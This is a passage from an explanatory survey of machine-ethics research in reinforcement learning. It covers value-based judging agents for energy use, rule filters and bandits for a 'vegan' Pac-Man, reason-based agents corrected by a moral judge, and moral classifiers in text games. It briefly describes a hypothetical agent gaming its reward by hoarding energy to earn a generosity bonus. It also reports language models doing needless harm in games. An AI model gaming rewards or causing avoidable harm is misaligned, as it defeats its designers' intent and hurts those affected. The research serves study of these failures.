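Chaput tried to spare users this work by grouping dilemmas automatically. One method grouped two dilemmas together if all five exploration profiles classified them the same way. It produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, more than half of which appeared only once. A clustering algorithm, which groups situations by how close together they are, also created far too many groups. Distance is a poor guide (Chapter 6), because a change from 2:00 to 2:01 may not matter to a user, while a drop in comfort from 50 to 49 per cent may change what they want.

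### Where the scores for each value come from

QSOM-MORL takes its rewards from an earlier system, *AJAR* (2023), in which separate programs called judging agents each score the learning agent's actions against one moral value. According to Chapter 5 of the thesis, *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, each judging agent has a list of arguments, with a condition for when each one applies. Some arguments support the learning agent's conduct, some count against it, and some only defeat other arguments.

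Suppose an argument in the household's favour is that it did not consume too much energy. A second argument, that it consumed more than average, attacks the first. A third, that it had been short of energy for several steps, attacks the second. If only the first two apply, the first is defeated and the household gets no credit. If all three apply, the third defeats the second, and the first counts again. In general, the judging agent accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats the process with the arguments that remain. It then calculates the reward from the accepted arguments:

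reward = arguments for / (arguments for + arguments against)

With three arguments for and one against, the reward is 0.75. If there are none of either kind, it is 0.5.

This makes it fairly easy to build exceptions into the reward and to repair mistakes. Chapter 5 describes a hypothetical agent that hoards energy at one step so that it can give it away at the next and earn a reward for generosity. An engineer looking only at the numbers would see the reward alternate between, say, 0.2 and 0.8. The list of active arguments would show why. The engineer could then add an argument that applies when the agent has just hoarded energy, and let it attack the argument that rewards giving.

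The rewards are rather coarse, however. If an argument applies only to households that use no more than 10 per cent above the average, a household that cuts its use from 20 to 12 per cent above the average gets no credit. When there are no arguments against, three arguments in favour give the same reward of 1 as four. In the experiments, learning agents scored above 0.9 in every scenario, but this score was the average reward from the judging agents themselves. The results show that agents can learn from such rewards, but not whether people would agree with them.

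AJAR originally merged the judging agents' rewards into one number, either by averaging them or by taking the lowest. Taking the lowest makes the agent work on its weakest value, but it fails if a badly designed judging agent can never give more than 0.2, because progress on the other values then never affects the reward. Chaput solved this by picking one of the rewards at random, with a higher probability for lower ones. If the rewards are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the lowest has a 75 per cent chance of being picked. QSOM-MORL passes the whole list of rewards to the learning agent, so it doesn't need to merge them.

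Its users still have no say in what each value means. The judging agent for environmental sustainability discourages trade with the national grid. A user who knows the grid runs mostly on wind power at night can choose to buy from it, but the screen will show that choice as bad for the environment.

### 42 questions in 10,000 steps

Chaput and colleagues tested QSOM-MORL with four values (well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability). One author acted as the user for 10,000 steps and had to define 42 contexts, most of them within the first 50 steps. The first context covered only one step, because the simulation starts with unrealistic default readings, but the next two covered about 400 and 800 dilemmas. The agent started with 45 actions at each step. Removing dominated actions left 16 on average, and removing near-duplicates left between two and seven, or four on average.

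All 10,000 steps were dilemmas. Chapter 6 suggests that the thresholds may have been too high and describes the test as a sort of worst case for the user. For such a test, 42 questions is encouraging, and each context covered an average of 238 dilemmas.

Asking few questions does not show that the agent did what its user wanted. A user who drew one context around every possible situation would have to answer only once, and the agent would then repeat the same action forever. To find out whether 42 contexts were enough, the researchers would have had to show the user a sample of the agent's automatic choices and ask if he agreed with them, but they report no such check. The user was Chaput, who had designed the system and so understood what the thresholds and ranges would do. He lacked the time and resources for a panel of ordinary users. He designed three programmed users, including a "flexible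 ecologist" that picks the greenest option that keeps comfort above a threshold, but the chapter's results cover only his own run.

The researchers separately tested the quality of the options by generating 20 random sets of weights and letting an agent follow each one for 10,000 steps. Every agent came close to a perfect score on at least one value, but all scored around 0.2 for environmental sustainability. The hypervolume was 0.103, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect scores for all four values. A single policy that scored 0.57 on each value would give about the same hypervolume. The environmental scores explain much of the low hypervolume, because if no policy scores more than 0.2 on one value, the hypervolume cannot exceed 0.2 even when the other three scores are perfect.

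This matters to users as well as engineers. If all four options on a menu are bad for the environment, an ecologist has little to decide, and the agent will keep reporting dilemmas that better training might have removed. Telling users what the agent can achieve would help them set realistic thresholds, but it could also lead them to lower their expectations to whatever the agent can do (Chapter 6).

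The scores on the menu can also mislead, because a Q-value depends on what the agent does later. QSOM-MORL calculates Q-values as if the agent will keep following the exploration profile that found the action, but in use the agent follows the user's stored choices. The January household might pick the living-room option because its comfort score is 0.6, even though part of that score comes from heating the whole house later in the night, which the family's other choices rule out.

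### What it costs to ask

Each question takes some effort to answer. With four options on the screen, the user has to compare 16 scores and 24 amounts of energy. To define a context, the user then has to set a lower and an upper limit for each of the 11 quantities the agent observes. Over 42 contexts, that comes to 924 limits, although a user could leave many at their widest setting. According to Chapter 6, the prototype's interface would almost certainly confuse lay users.

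Adding more values would make this worse. Each action is more likely to be best on at least one value, so the menu gets longer, and less likely to meet all the thresholds. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar difficulty for methods that ask people to compare behaviours. People can say which of two behaviours is better for a single objective, but they often struggle to rank all the behaviours overall, and covering every objective takes more comparisons as objectives are added.

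The questions also come at bad times. The simulator's annual profile has hourly entries, and if each step is an hour, most of the 42 questions would come in the first two days, including at night. Chaput suggests that an agent facing a new dilemma at 3 a.m. could take a default action, such as the one with the best average, and save the dilemma for the user to settle later. This is sensible for heating, where a mistake means one chilly night, but it would not help an agent whose first action cannot be undone. The Jiminy architecture, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes it, avoids the delay by consulting symbolic models of the people concerned instead of the people themselves, but somebody has to build those models and keep them accurate.

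Chapter 6 advises users to set their thresholds too high rather than too low. If they are too high, the agent asks too often, but if they are too low, it settles real dilemmas by itself and may do something the user would reject. This advice assumes that people answer the hundredth question as carefully as the first. A tired user can easily stop the questions by drawing very wide contexts, and the agent will then apply a careless answer hundreds of times.

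Whether a wide context is worth narrowing depends on how often its stored choice is wrong. Suppose a context covers 800 future dilemmas and the user would have chosen differently in 5 per cent of them, so the agent would take 40 unwanted actions. If one more question would prevent all 40, and the user finds answering it as annoying as ten unwanted actions, the question is well worth answering. However, the user doesn't know the 5 per cent figure, because the agent never asks about situations it already recognises. An occasional spot check would provide an estimate, but would require a few extra questions.

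Problems with a context can be hard to see when a user defines it. If a family installs the system in July and leaves the temperature range at its widest, the agent will apply their July choice in January. Even a carefully defined context can include only what the agent observes. Suppose the family has a newborn baby staying for a week in January and chooses to heat the whole house. The agent can't detect the baby, so it will keep heating the whole house on cold evenings after the baby has left. Chaput considers it an advantage that users can draw on knowledge the machine lacks, but the agent stores their choice without the reason for it.

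The family may also change its mind. Replacing a stored action or adjusting a range is technically easy, but the prototype has no screen for it. The user must also first notice that an old answer no longer fits. The options are harder to update because QSOM-MORL stops learning new actions after the bootstrap phase. If the family buys a heat pump that needs a third as much electricity, the agent will keep drawing the old amount. Chaput proposes retraining the agent at intervals, or storing a rule in place of an action. The rule "choose the greenest option with a comfort score of at least 0.5" selects the living-room option in January and would still make sense with a new set of options.

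*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) describes a method that stores something close to such a rule, an order of priority among the objectives for each context. The method combines the policies for the different contexts into one that keeps the agent from getting stuck in a loop. The paper tests it in simulation and on a mobile robot. A strict order of priority would not suit the January household, because it would heat the whole house if comfort came first and leave the heating off if ecology did. The method also assumes that the contexts and their priorities are already known or can be inferred from expert data. The paper acknowledges that choosing them raises ethical questions beyond the technical problem.

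Answering questions can benefit users too. Chaput and colleagues hope it will help people notice conflicts they had overlooked and reconsider their preferences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues favour collecting feedback while the agent learns because it encourages people to reflect on their values. This process also gives the system some influence over its users' preferences.

### Comparing ways to involve the user

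In their review of multi-objective methods, Deschamps and colleagues list four features they consider desirable in an ethical agent. It should prioritize the user's experience, which includes helping people make informed decisions with little mental effort. It should also adapt as preferences and society change, follow a set of norms, and take other agents into account. They note that these features can conflict, for example when a user wants something the norms forbid. Their review covers methods including QSOM-MORL, MORAL, GUTS, DWPI and Q-steering.

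| Method | What people provide | Features the review credits it with |
|---|---|---|
| QSOM-MORL | Thresholds, contexts and choices of action | User's experience |
| MORAL | Demonstrations, then choices between pairs of attempts | User's experience |
| GUTS | Answers to a limited number of questions | User's experience |
| DWPI | Demonstrations by the user | User's experience |
| Q-steering | A target that the user can change during or after training | User's experience, adaptation |
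| Ethical embedding for several values | A value system, built into the environment by its designer | Norms |

None of these methods has all four features. The review is slightly too critical of QSOM-MORL, which trained in a simulation alongside 26 other agents and has a judging agent that compares comfort across buildings. The review's criticism on norms is fair, because the judging agents lower the scores of bad conduct but nothing prevents a user from choosing it and storing that choice. MORAL is safer in this respect, because its users can only rebalance what the demonstrators taught.

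Unlike QSOM-MORL, GUTS has a proven limit on how many questions it asks. It can also learn preferences that no weighted sum expresses, such as the January household's liking for the compromise. But it works only on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks from the same options and its choice has no effect on later situations. A heating agent that drains the battery in the evening has different options by morning. All of these designs need feedback that is exact enough for an algorithm to use and still simple for the user to give. Another interactive method, *Conciliator Steering*, starts from this difficulty.

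The QSOM-MORL group has since turned to changing preferences. In *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026) look for ways to keep adapting an agent to preferences that may be complex and non-linear. The group's current project, Acceler-AI, aims to combine continuous but non-invasive interaction with users, lifelong learning, and norms that limit what the agent can learn. This would cover three of the four features. The project also includes research on several agents learning together.

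Chapter 7 calls for field experiments to find out whether people can use such a system, which better learning algorithms will not show. It also suggests a comparative moral Turing test, in which evaluators read descriptions of what a person and a machine did and say which acted less morally. The machine passes if evaluators do not pick it significantly more often than the person. This would test whether outsiders find the agent's conduct acceptable. The January family would need a different test, in which its members lived with the agent for a winter and then marked which of a sample of its decisions they would have made differently.

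## How can an agent tell when a moral rule applies and when it gives way?

The January household's stored choice remains after the baby's visit ends, but a rule such as "heat the whole house while the baby is here" would stop applying when the baby left. To follow such rules, an agent has to detect whether the condition holds and know what to do when another rule requires the opposite. Two research groups tried different solutions on the same video game, and a later design lets people correct an agent's rules one case at a time.

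### A Pac-Man that should not eat ghosts

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze where ghosts roam. Touching a ghost normally loses the game, but after Pac-Man eats a special capsule, the ghosts are briefly "scared" and it can eat them for extra points. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, wanted an agent that played well but left scared ghosts alone, a variant that later researchers called vegan Pac-Man. A dot is worth 10 points, a ghost 200, a win 500, a loss −500 and each step −1. The highest possible score is about 2,170 for a player who eats ghosts and 1,370 for one who does not.

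Their system trains two policies in advance. One learns only to score points, and averaged 1,676 over 100 games. The other learns from a reward that inverse reinforcement learning fitted to 100 demonstrations of play that avoids eating ghosts. A program, not a person, produced the demonstrations after training with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, and it moved at random 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. On roughly the game's own scale, the fitted reward gives −930 for eating a ghost, −225 for losing, 53 for winning and 3 for a dot. The policy trained on it averaged 1,269 points and 0.03 ghosts eaten per game.

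The algorithm could easily find a rule about ghosts because its reward could depend on only four things (dots eaten, ghosts eaten, winning and losing). Demonstrations from a messier world would not come with such a short list of things that might matter.

A contextual bandit, an algorithm that uses information about the situation to pick one of a few options, then decides which policy controls Pac-Man. The only information it receives is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. Each training step runs as follows:

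1. For each policy, the bandit draws a random guess about how the policy's payoff depends on the distance. The guesses vary widely at first and less as evidence builds up, so it tries both policies early on and settles later.
2. It picks the policy with the higher predicted payoff, and Pac-Man makes that policy's next move.
3. It calculates the payoff of the move from both rewards.
4. It updates its estimate for the policy it picked.

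The payoff in the third step is

payoff = λ·(r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ)·(r_R + γV_R)

where r_C is the move's reward under the fitted constraint, r_R is its reward in the game, and V_C and V_R are the returns that the two policies can expect from the next state. γ is the discount factor. The user sets λ between 0 and 1 to say how much the constraint counts.

Eating a ghost gains 200 points in the game and loses about 930 on the constraint. If only that move counts, it is worthwhile when λ is below about 0.18. In the experiment, where later rewards also counted, the agent switched from eating many ghosts to eating almost none as λ rose from 0.215 to 0.22, much like the jump at w = 0.4 on the walk to work.

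At moderate values of λ, the bandit learned to use the constrained policy whenever a ghost was scared and the points-seeking policy the rest of the time. It learned this without being told when the rule mattered. This is a neat result, but the only fact the bandit received about the game was whether a ghost was scared, and the rule depends on that fact.

### Rules that other rules can defeat

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) write moral rules in defeasible deontic logic, a formal system for reasoning about duties and permissions in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Their normative supervisor is a program that uses these rules to check Pac-Man's possible moves before the policy chooses one. A strict rule has no exceptions, while a defeasible rule holds unless something overrides it. A defeater can block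 a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite one. Programmers can also rank one rule above another.

Neufeld and colleagues explain the ranking with letters, but an invented hospital robot makes it easier to follow. Its "quiet" rule forbids sounding the horn at night. Its "warning" rule requires sounding the horn if somebody is about to step into its path. Both are defeasible, and the warning rule ranks higher. At 3 a.m., a nurse is about to step into the robot's path. The logic first checks for an applicable rule that requires sounding the horn, and finds the warning rule. It then checks for applicable rules that require the opposite, and finds the quiet rule. Finally, it checks whether a stronger applicable rule beats the quiet rule. The warning rule does, so the robot must sound its horn.

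If nobody is in the doorway, the warning rule does not apply and the robot keeps its horn silent. If someone is there, both rules apply, and without the ranking the logic would establish neither a duty to sound the horn nor a duty to stay quiet. If the warning rule were only a defeater, the robot would be allowed to sound the horn but not required to. If the quiet rule were also strict, the robot would not be allowed to sound it. The same structure could let an ambulance into a park that bans vehicles.

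For Pac-Man, the supervisor also needs rules that connect "do not eat ghosts" to actual moves. Under one of these, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could reach the square to the north. The supervisor removes the moves that the rules forbid, and the ordinary policy picks the best remaining move. If the rules forbid every move, the supervisor scores each move as the number of rules that apply if Pac-Man makes it minus the number that it defeats, and recommends the move with the highest score. The score doesn't reflect how serious the rules are, so a move that breaks two trivial rules can score lower than a move that breaks one serious rule.

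Neufeld and colleagues trained an agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000 games under each set of rules:

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Do not eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts and keep off the capsules | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and keep out of the areas around the capsules | 0% | −175 | 0 |

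They describe the vegan results as comparable to those of Noothigattu and colleagues, citing 1,268.5 points and 0.03 ghosts. In the 2018 paper, however, those figures come from the constrained policy playing alone, without the bandit, so the comparison does not show whether a bandit or a supervisor is the better way to combine a rule with a game.

Neufeld and colleagues used the supervisor's log to find that nearly all the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man had a scared ghost on either side. They proved that the only other trap was a dead end with a ghost at its entrance. They also found a case they had not foreseen in an early run with the blue-ghost rule. Pac-Man and the blue ghost entered a capsule's square at the same moment, the capsule made the ghost scared, and Pac-Man ate the ghost without breaking any rule. They added a rule that keeps Pac-Man away from capsule squares when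 the blue ghost is near.

The logic can also express what an agent should do once it has broken a rule. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In one position where no move complied with the rules, this left staying put as the only recommendation. A single penalty for eating ghosts could not distinguish between eating one while still and eating one while moving.

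Both systems are several years old. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the supervisor with a different logic program and tested it on the same vegan and vegetarian games. Other researchers have moved the rules into training, or into the policy itself, to avoid the problems that arise when a filter and a policy conflict.

### Facts, reasons and a judge

Programmers must write every rule and ranking for the supervisor. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, describes an agent that starts with no moral rules and learns them from corrections. The design builds on a framework by Baum and colleagues and on the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons. In that logic, a fact about the situation can be a reason, and a default rule links the reason to a duty.

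The test world is a small grid with two shores and a bridge. The agent has to deliver a package across the river. Somebody may be on the bridge, where a collision can push them into the water, and somebody else may fall in from the shore and drown. The agent can learn two rules:

- if somebody is on the bridge, do not push them off
- if somebody is in the water, rescue them

At each step, the algorithm does the following:

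1. It reads off which morally relevant facts are true, such as "somebody is in the water".
2. It checks which duties conflict, meaning that no single action is compatible with both.
3. It looks for a set of rules whose conditions hold, which do not contradict one another, and which no stronger rule defeats. If several sets qualify, it picks one at random.
4. If the chosen set includes a goal, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that goal takes over. If it includes only prohibitions, the delivery policy stays in control, but a filter called a shield blocks the forbidden actions.
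5. If a "moral judge" objects to the action, the judge names the neglected duty and the fact that supports it. The agent adds this rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it has just followed.

Suppose the agent has learned the rules to rescue people and not to push them, but not how to rank the two. It is about to step onto the bridge, where one person is in the way and another is drowning beyond. Stepping forward breaks the rule against pushing and staying back breaks the rule to rescue, so the agent picks at random and stays back. The judge answers with "rescue" and "somebody is in the water". From then on, the agent ranks rescuing above not pushing, so it will step forward in the same position.

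The judge could be a group of people, and most people naturally give a reason when they correct someone, but in the experiments it was a program with fixed rules. After 100 episodes of its feedback, the agent had learned both rules and the intended ranking. In 1,000 test episodes, it delivered every package and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which somebody ended up in the water. It pushed somebody off the bridge in 44 episodes, exactly those in which it had detected a conflict.

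Those 44 collisions were avoidable. Dargasz also trained an agent by ethical embedding, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method for calculating the weight on a moral reward. That agent completed all 1,000 deliveries and all 874 rescues that arose, and never pushed anyone. It had learned that there was time to wait one step for the bridge to clear, which let it fulfil both duties. The reason-based agent cannot find this solution, because its algorithm treats the duty to rescue as a duty to make the rescue network's next move, and so counts waiting as a breach.

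Dargasz defends the agent's ranking on the grounds that the judge does not know how long a person can stay afloat. This is reasonable for a single emergency but less convincing after hundreds of them. In a further test, Dargasz made collisions push people into the water half the time, made drowning random, and started every episode in the dilemma. With a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the agent completed 761 rescues in 1,000 episodes and pushed somebody in 456. With a 30 per cent chance, it completed 413 rescues and pushed somebody in 450. The ranking stayed the same because the agent's rules do not include the odds of drowning. Dargasz accepts that the later figures may make people object to the ranking, and discusses whether a judge should see them.

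A fixed ranking also has a philosophical problem. Knoks and Slavkovik criticize ethical embedding for several values because it applies the same order of values in every situation. In their example, the drowning child outweighs the dinner promise, but they point out that in other situations a promise might matter more than somebody's welfare. One version of Horty's logic lets reasons change the ranking, but Dargasz uses the version with a fixed ranking.

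The learning rule makes this worse because, as published, it only adds rankings and never removes them. If the judge later saw a strong swimmer in the water and a small child on the bridge, and ruled that not pushing comes first, the agent would rank each rule above the other. Under the algorithm's definitions, each would defeat the other and neither would bind, so the agent would go on delivering its package. Programmers could prevent this if they thought to add "the person can swim" to the list of facts beforehand, so that the judge could teach a separate rule about it.

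An agent and a judge can also agree about duties but disagree about actions. In the tests, the judge expected the agent to stay off an occupied bridge and to rescue the person who had fallen in first. The agent's networks had learned only to avoid collisions and to reach the nearest person. The judge therefore kept objecting even though the agent's rules matched its own, and the agent ignored the objections because there was nothing in its rules to change.

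### What each design needs from people

| | Policy orchestration | Normative supervisor | Reason-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Demonstrations, the features that the reward can depend on, and λ | Every rule, exception and ranking, and what each move counts as | A list of relevant facts, a reward for training each duty's network, and corrections |
| What an observer can find out | Which policy is in control | Which rule ruled out a move | Which facts and rules produced the duty, but not why a network chose its move |
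| What happens in an unforeseen situation | The bandit extrapolates from the features it has | The supervisor allows anything that no rule forbids | The agent carries on with its task until the judge objects |

The explanations differ in how much they would help somebody with a complaint. The person on the bridge could do little with "The constrained policy was in control", but could dispute "Somebody was drowning, and rescuing ranks above not pushing". Knoks and Slavkovik favour designs that can explain an overall verdict through the reasons for and against it, and the reason-based agent does this best. The supervisor comes close, since its log can show which rules applied and which were overridden.

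None of the designs makes an agent cautious in unfamiliar situations. If somebody were hanging from the bridge's railing, neither on the bridge nor in the water, no rule would apply. The supervisor would therefore allow every move, and the reason-based agent would walk past. The judge could not correct the agent, because corrections must cite a fact on the agent's list, which has no entry for people on railings. The orchestrated agent would do no better, because its reward has no term for them either.

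Dargasz tested a milder surprise by moving the place where people fell in from the shore to the bridge. The agent still derived the duty to rescue, but its rescue network usually headed for the old spot, and it completed 99 rescues in 396 episodes. The agent trained by ethical embedding did worse, with 61 in 791. The reason-based agent recovered once Dargasz replaced its rescue network, while the other agent needed a new ethical weight and complete retraining. Separating the rules from the skills made the agent easier to repair but did not prevent the failure.

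### The objective behind the filter

One objection to filters such as the supervisor and the shield is that they stop an agent from acting on its objective without changing the objective. A vegan Pac-Man's policy still assigns 200 points to a ghost, so it will lead Pac-Man to wherever ghosts are easy to catch.

The Pac-Man results give this objection some support. Neufeld and colleagues tested the vegan rule on two policies, one that had learned to hunt scared ghosts and one that had learned to avoid all ghosts. With the same filter, the hunting agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games and the avoiding agent ate about 20. The filter works one move at a time, so it cannot keep Pac-Man out of a corridor where every move will soon be forbidden.

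Neufeld and colleagues also tried a rule that let Pac-Man eat freely once it had eaten one ghost. Under this rule, Pac-Man broke the vegan rule in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts in total. They suggest that the extra rewards drew it into more traps. That may be right, but the ordinary vegan agent ate 43 ghosts, and a difference of 12 violations in 1,000 games could easily be due to chance.

A filter can also leave an agent stuck. When Pac-Man had to avoid the capsules, its policy kept choosing the blocked direction, and the next-best move was sometimes to stand still until a ghost caught it. Dargasz reproduced the problem with two bridges, one of them permanently blocked by a person. An agent trained without the shield kept trying to cross the blocked bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. When trained with the shield on, it learned to use the other bridge, made all 1,000 deliveries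 and pushed nobody.

Training with the filter is therefore a good answer to the complaint that filtered agents get stuck, but it does not answer the objection about objectives. Dargasz next moved the person to the bridge that the agent had learned to use. The shield's network had never trained on that layout and failed to flag the danger, and the agent pushed someone 438 times in 1,000 episodes. The agent's delivery reward did not account for people, so nothing else stopped it once the shield failed.

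A more direct approach is to change the objective. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor during training to punish violations instead of blocking them. With a more elaborate set of rules about benevolence, Pac-Man ended up behaving like the vegan version. But someone has to set the size of the punishment, which brings back the problem of choosing a weight. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, describes the same difficulty with "normative restraining bolts", which penalise violations of rules written in logic. Their designers had to tune the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changed. The article proposes a successor, ordered normative restraining bolts, which treats each norm as a separate objective in multi-objective reinforcement learning. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning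 Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) don't use rewards at all. They check whether a trained policy meets obligations stated in logic, and modify the policy if it does not.

Leaving the objective alone has advantages. Neufeld and colleagues could switch Pac-Man from vegan to vegetarian by deleting one rule, whereas an agent with the rule in its reward would need retraining. A filter also keeps working however large the task reward becomes, while a fixed penalty can become too small to deter the agent. For an agent that can do serious harm, it makes sense to use a penalty during training to steer it away from traps and a filter during deployment to catch what the penalty missed. Neufeld and colleagues suggest something similar, using their supervisor as a last-minute check on an agent that already plans ethically.

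## Can a language model judge what a situation calls for?

The reason-based agent walked past the person on the bridge's railing because its list of relevant facts had no entry for people on railings. A description of the scene, such as "a man is hanging from the railing and shouting for help", includes that fact without needing a list. Given this description, a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text, can output a judgment of whether walking past is wrong. Researchers have used such judgments to change an agent's choices, to supply its reward, and to train other language models.

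In the terms of the missing-feature argument, text makes o(s) much larger. A hospital vehicle with no emergency sensor might still receive the dispatcher's note, "walker collapsed by the pond, not breathing". The January household could type "my sister's baby is here until Sunday", and a language model could work out that the house should be warm and that the reason ends on Sunday. The designer would not have to foresee either situation. But o(s) still leaves out whatever nobody wrote down. If the dispatcher writes only "pond, now", o(s) does not include the walker's collapse. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, point out that language models judge a dilemma as presented and cannot investigate what is missing from it.

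### A conscience for text adventures

The early experiments used text-based computer games, in which the player reads a description of a scene and types a command such as "open the door". Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, turned 25 such games from the 1980s into a test called Jiminy Cricket. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling every morally relevant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. The games' own points are a poor moral guide, since 17.2 per cent of the actions that earn points on experts' winning routes are immoral.

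The agent works in three steps. A language model, GPT-2, proposes commands that make sense in the scene. A neural network then estimates a Q-value for each command from the game's points. Finally, a classifier, which is another language model trained on everyday moral judgements, gives each command an immorality score f, and the agent adjusts the Q-value:

Q′ = Q − γ·1[f > τ]

The bracket equals 1 if the score is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Here γ is the size of the penalty, not a discount factor, and Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 10. Suppose the agent is in a shop and needs a lantern, and τ is 0.5:

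| Command | Q | Immorality score | Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the lantern | 6 | 0.9 | −4 |
| Buy the lantern | 5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Leave the shop | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

The agent buys the lantern. A penalty this large effectively bans any command the classifier flags, unless it flags them all. In that case every command loses 10, and the agent does what it would have done without a conscience.

Over the 25 games, the conscience reduced average immorality per episode by 39 per cent, from 3.13 to 1.90, while the share of the game completed fell only from 3.68 to 3.64 per cent. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 64 per cent, which does not match its table.) Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for just over half of the reduction, and immorality rose in three others. When the researchers replaced the classifier with the students' labels, immorality fell to 0.13, with 3.52 per cent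 completion. The adjustment to the Q-values therefore works well, and most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's wrong scores.

Some scores are wrong because the classifier reads only the word "I", the command and a full stop, ignoring nearly all the text that describes the agent's world. "I take the lantern." gets the same score whether the lantern belongs to the agent or to the shopkeeper. The students' labels have a different limitation. They mark an act as immoral if it has a bad side, even if something else outweighs it, so stealing medicine to save a life would still be marked as immoral. An agent can therefore get a low immorality score by doing few harmful things, even if it didn't do what each scene called for.

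Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a moral reward, deducting 0.5 each time the agent did something the classifier flagged. This reduced immorality only to 2.15, or to 1.26 with the students' labels. They still see one advantage in using a reward, because it comes after the action and can take the consequences into account, whereas a penalty on the Q-value has to be set before the command is carried out.

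### What good conduct costs in points

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger collection of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player picks from a list of actions, and labels record deception, killing, power-seeking and other faults. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents on ten of the games. One agent, from Pan and colleagues, has an "artificial conscience" that adjusts Q-values during training much as in Jiminy Cricket, but its classifier reads the scene as well as the action.

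| Agent | Game points | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained for points, then steered at half strength | 15.6 | 100 |
| Trained for points, then steered at full strength | 11.9 | 95 |

The conscience cost the agent 7 per cent of its points and removed 35 per cent of its violations, which is a good bargain.

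Steering is Mujtaba and colleagues' own method. It leaves the trained agent alone and mixes its preferences with a classifier's when it acts:

π(a) = (1 − α)·P_agent(a) + α·P_classifier(a)

Suppose the agent would kill a guard with probability 0.8 and sneak past with probability 0.2, while the classifier's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. At α = 0.5, the agent kills the guard with probability 0.45.

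Steering works much better against the fault it targets than the table's averages indicate. Agents steered at full strength earn no more than random play, but the steered rows average over agents that each avoided one kind of fault, such as killing or spying, and steering an agent away from killing does not discourage spying. When killing was the target, full steering reduced it to 50, compared with 162 for the points-only agent and 102 for the agent with the conscience. Steering also needs no retraining, so a user who objects to lying more than to trespassing can change the target immediately.

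### Newer models in the same games

An agent that completes under 4 per cent of a game never reaches most of its opportunities to do harm. The experts' winning routes have an average immorality of 14.12, so finishing the games seems to require some harm. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) had language models play the Jiminy Cricket games, gave them the official hint booklets and added up the harm from the students' labels.

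| Model | Progress | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.0% | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 61.4% | 31.4 |
| o3 | 60.4% | 17.2 |

Grok 4 and o3 made about the same progress, but Grok 4 did almost twice as much harm. Much of Grok 4's harm was therefore unnecessary for that progress. The harm figures are not comparable with those from 2021, because these runs lasted up to 500 steps instead of 100.

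All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that includes harm in both sets of games. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average at the time, 33.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. That average also covers virology questions and resistance to jailbreaks, so it is a weak guide to how a model treats characters in the games.

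### Writing the context into the reward

Developers commonly train conversational language models with a reward model, using the Bradley–Terry formula to fit it to raters' choices between pairs of replies. This creates a moral reward problem of its own, because a rater who sees only a question and two replies has to guess who is asking.

Suppose someone asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller. Reply A gives the figure, and reply B withholds it and offers a helpline number. Nine in ten raters would prefer A if the asker were a nurse on a ward, and nine in ten would prefer B if the asker were a teenager who had just written that she can't go on. If half the comparisons come from each case and the data don't show which is which, training fits the reward model to an even split, so it gives both replies the same reward.

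A context-conditioned reward model takes a written statement of the context as an extra input, so the reward is R(prompt, context, reply). In the example, it can learn to score A higher than B by ln 9, or about 2.2, for the nurse, and B higher than A by the same amount for the teenager. Such a statement was missing when a rater approved of throwing garbage because the passer-by was out of frame. But it helps only if the stated context is true. A teenager who types "I'm a nurse" gets the nurse's reply, and when the asker gives no context, somebody or something has to choose one.

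*Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) handles context at a later stage. It uses five classifiers, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, as separate reward models and trains one copy of a language model on each. Another model combines the five according to the context. Training on care raised the probability that the copy's replies conformed with care from 74.70 to 96.74 per cent. The same classifier provided both the reward and this score, so the result shows that the training worked but not that a person would find the replies more caring.

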